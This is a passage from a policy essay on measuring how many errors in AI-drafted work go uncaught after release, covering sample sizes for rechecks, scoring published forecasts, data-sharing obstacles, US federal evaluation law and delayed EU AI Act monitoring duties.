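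*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which Colorado's labour department tested a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefit claims. Staff liked the tool, and the results looked better than the department's historical figures, but staff with the tool were no faster than the control group. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed to the tool an improvement that happened without it.

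In a staged release, experts would have to recheck about 2,300 letters from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in u from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 0.4% would take only about 720. Both numbers increase if letters from the same team tend to contain the same mistakes. The developer must also keep the old model available until the last team switches. After that, the office could keep a small random share of its work on the old process, as Ho and colleagues suggest for testing new AI features.

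### Publishing and scoring a forecast

Once institutions measure u, a developer could publish a forecast of it before release and let others score it. The forecast would name the kind of work, the definition of an error, the checks that the institution uses and the period it covers. For the housing office, the developer might predict 0.9%, from a 2% error rate and a 45% miss rate measured with planted errors. After the period ended, the office would report:

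- the model version and the dates it was in use
- how many drafts staff approved, corrected and discarded
- how many approved letters experts rechecked, how they chose them, and what errors they found
- any changes in workload, staffing or type of letter since the forecast

OpenAI's scoring rule for forecasts of model behaviour, which favours the forecast that made the observed count most likely, would work here too. The developer's forecast of 0.9% can be compared with two simple alternatives, the old uncaught error rate (2%) and the usual calculation with the old miss rate (0.4%). Six errors in 500 letters are about 11 times as likely under 0.9% as under 0.4%, but only twice as likely as under 2%. One office's result therefore can't show that the developer's forecast was better than a forecast of no change. If ten offices each had the same result, their combined results would be more than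 a thousand times as likely under 0.9% as under 2%.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If an office reads that its staff will miss 45% of errors, it may tell them to slow down, and the forecast will then be wrong because they catch more errors than predicted. The office should therefore report any changes it makes, or have a third party keep the forecast sealed until the period ends. The developer should also name the participating institutions in advance, so that it can't later publish only favorable results.

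*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal to compare test results from before and after release so that each can improve the other. The report, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with AI companies, researchers and federal agencies. Workshop participants complained that no trusted standards existed for monitoring AI after release. The report also notes that the correct answers needed to check outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable.

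### Who holds the data

Nobody has all the information needed to score such a forecast:

| Information | Who has it | What discourages sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Test results from before release | Developer | Trade secrets |
| Requests and drafts | Institution, and sometimes the developer or a software supplier | Personal data and promises to business customers |
| Corrections and approvals | Institution | Cost of collecting and analysing them |
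| Errors found later | Institution and the people affected | Legal exposure |

Developers often don't know how customers use their models unless the companies that deploy the models tell them, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. An institution may not even know how its own employees use AI, because some use it through personal accounts. Outside researchers have even less information. At a 2024 workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that people who evaluate chatbots lack data on real conversations, and called for giving researchers access to company logs while protecting privacy.

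Contracts can prevent measurement altogether. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed an AI product licence that banned any "test or review" of the product. The supplier dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations.

Privacy may be the easiest obstacle to overcome, because scoring a forecast requires only counts. The housing office could report that its experts found 6 errors in 500 letters without sharing the letters. Liability is harder to overcome, because finding 6 errors in 500 letters means the year's other 9,500 probably contain over 100 more, and the office would have to decide whether to look for them. An institution that never checks avoids that decision, but its tenants are no better off. An independent body that published only combined results from many institutions would reduce each institution's legal risk, but it would need funding.

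### What US law allows and requires

Ho and colleagues argue that US federal agencies already have most of the legal authority they need. The strongest duties come from two 2025 memos by the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before using it and monitor it afterwards. Their contracts must allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation.

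Older laws are less specific. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and report results, and the Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan evaluations of significant programmes. Agencies decide which programmes are significant, so they could include AI systems and test them in randomised trials. Procurement rules also let them demand a trial of a new product before committing to buy it.

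Agencies have used little of this authority for AI. The Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications in 2024 that could affect people's rights, but its 2025 evaluation plan doesn't mention AI. The department reported that a system for identifying suspicious travellers and cargo had beaten every performance target, but none of those targets measured its accuracy or false alarms. Money is part of the problem. The Treasury has over 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators. A later administration could also withdraw the OMB memos without Congress's approval.

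None of the duties that Ho and colleagues describe specifically requires an agency to measure how many errors its reviewers miss. An agency could satisfy a general duty to monitor by tracking complaints or the time that staff save. But nothing in Ho and colleagues' account would prevent it from rechecking a random sample of approved decisions, and the OMB memos are a good reason to start.

### The EU's delayed monitoring duties

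Article 72 of the EU AI Act (summarised in Standard Intelligence's *Post-Market Monitoring*) requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data about each system throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. This could give developers some of the information they now lack about their customers' work.

The duty will take time to have much effect. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone its main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and access to essential services, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. If the template doesn't include rechecks of approved outputs, providers may well rely on complaints and incident reports. Guidance on reporting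 serious incidents is also late. The Commission consulted on a draft in September 2025 but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared.

High-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital's or employer's duty to monitor an upgrade may therefore depend on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.
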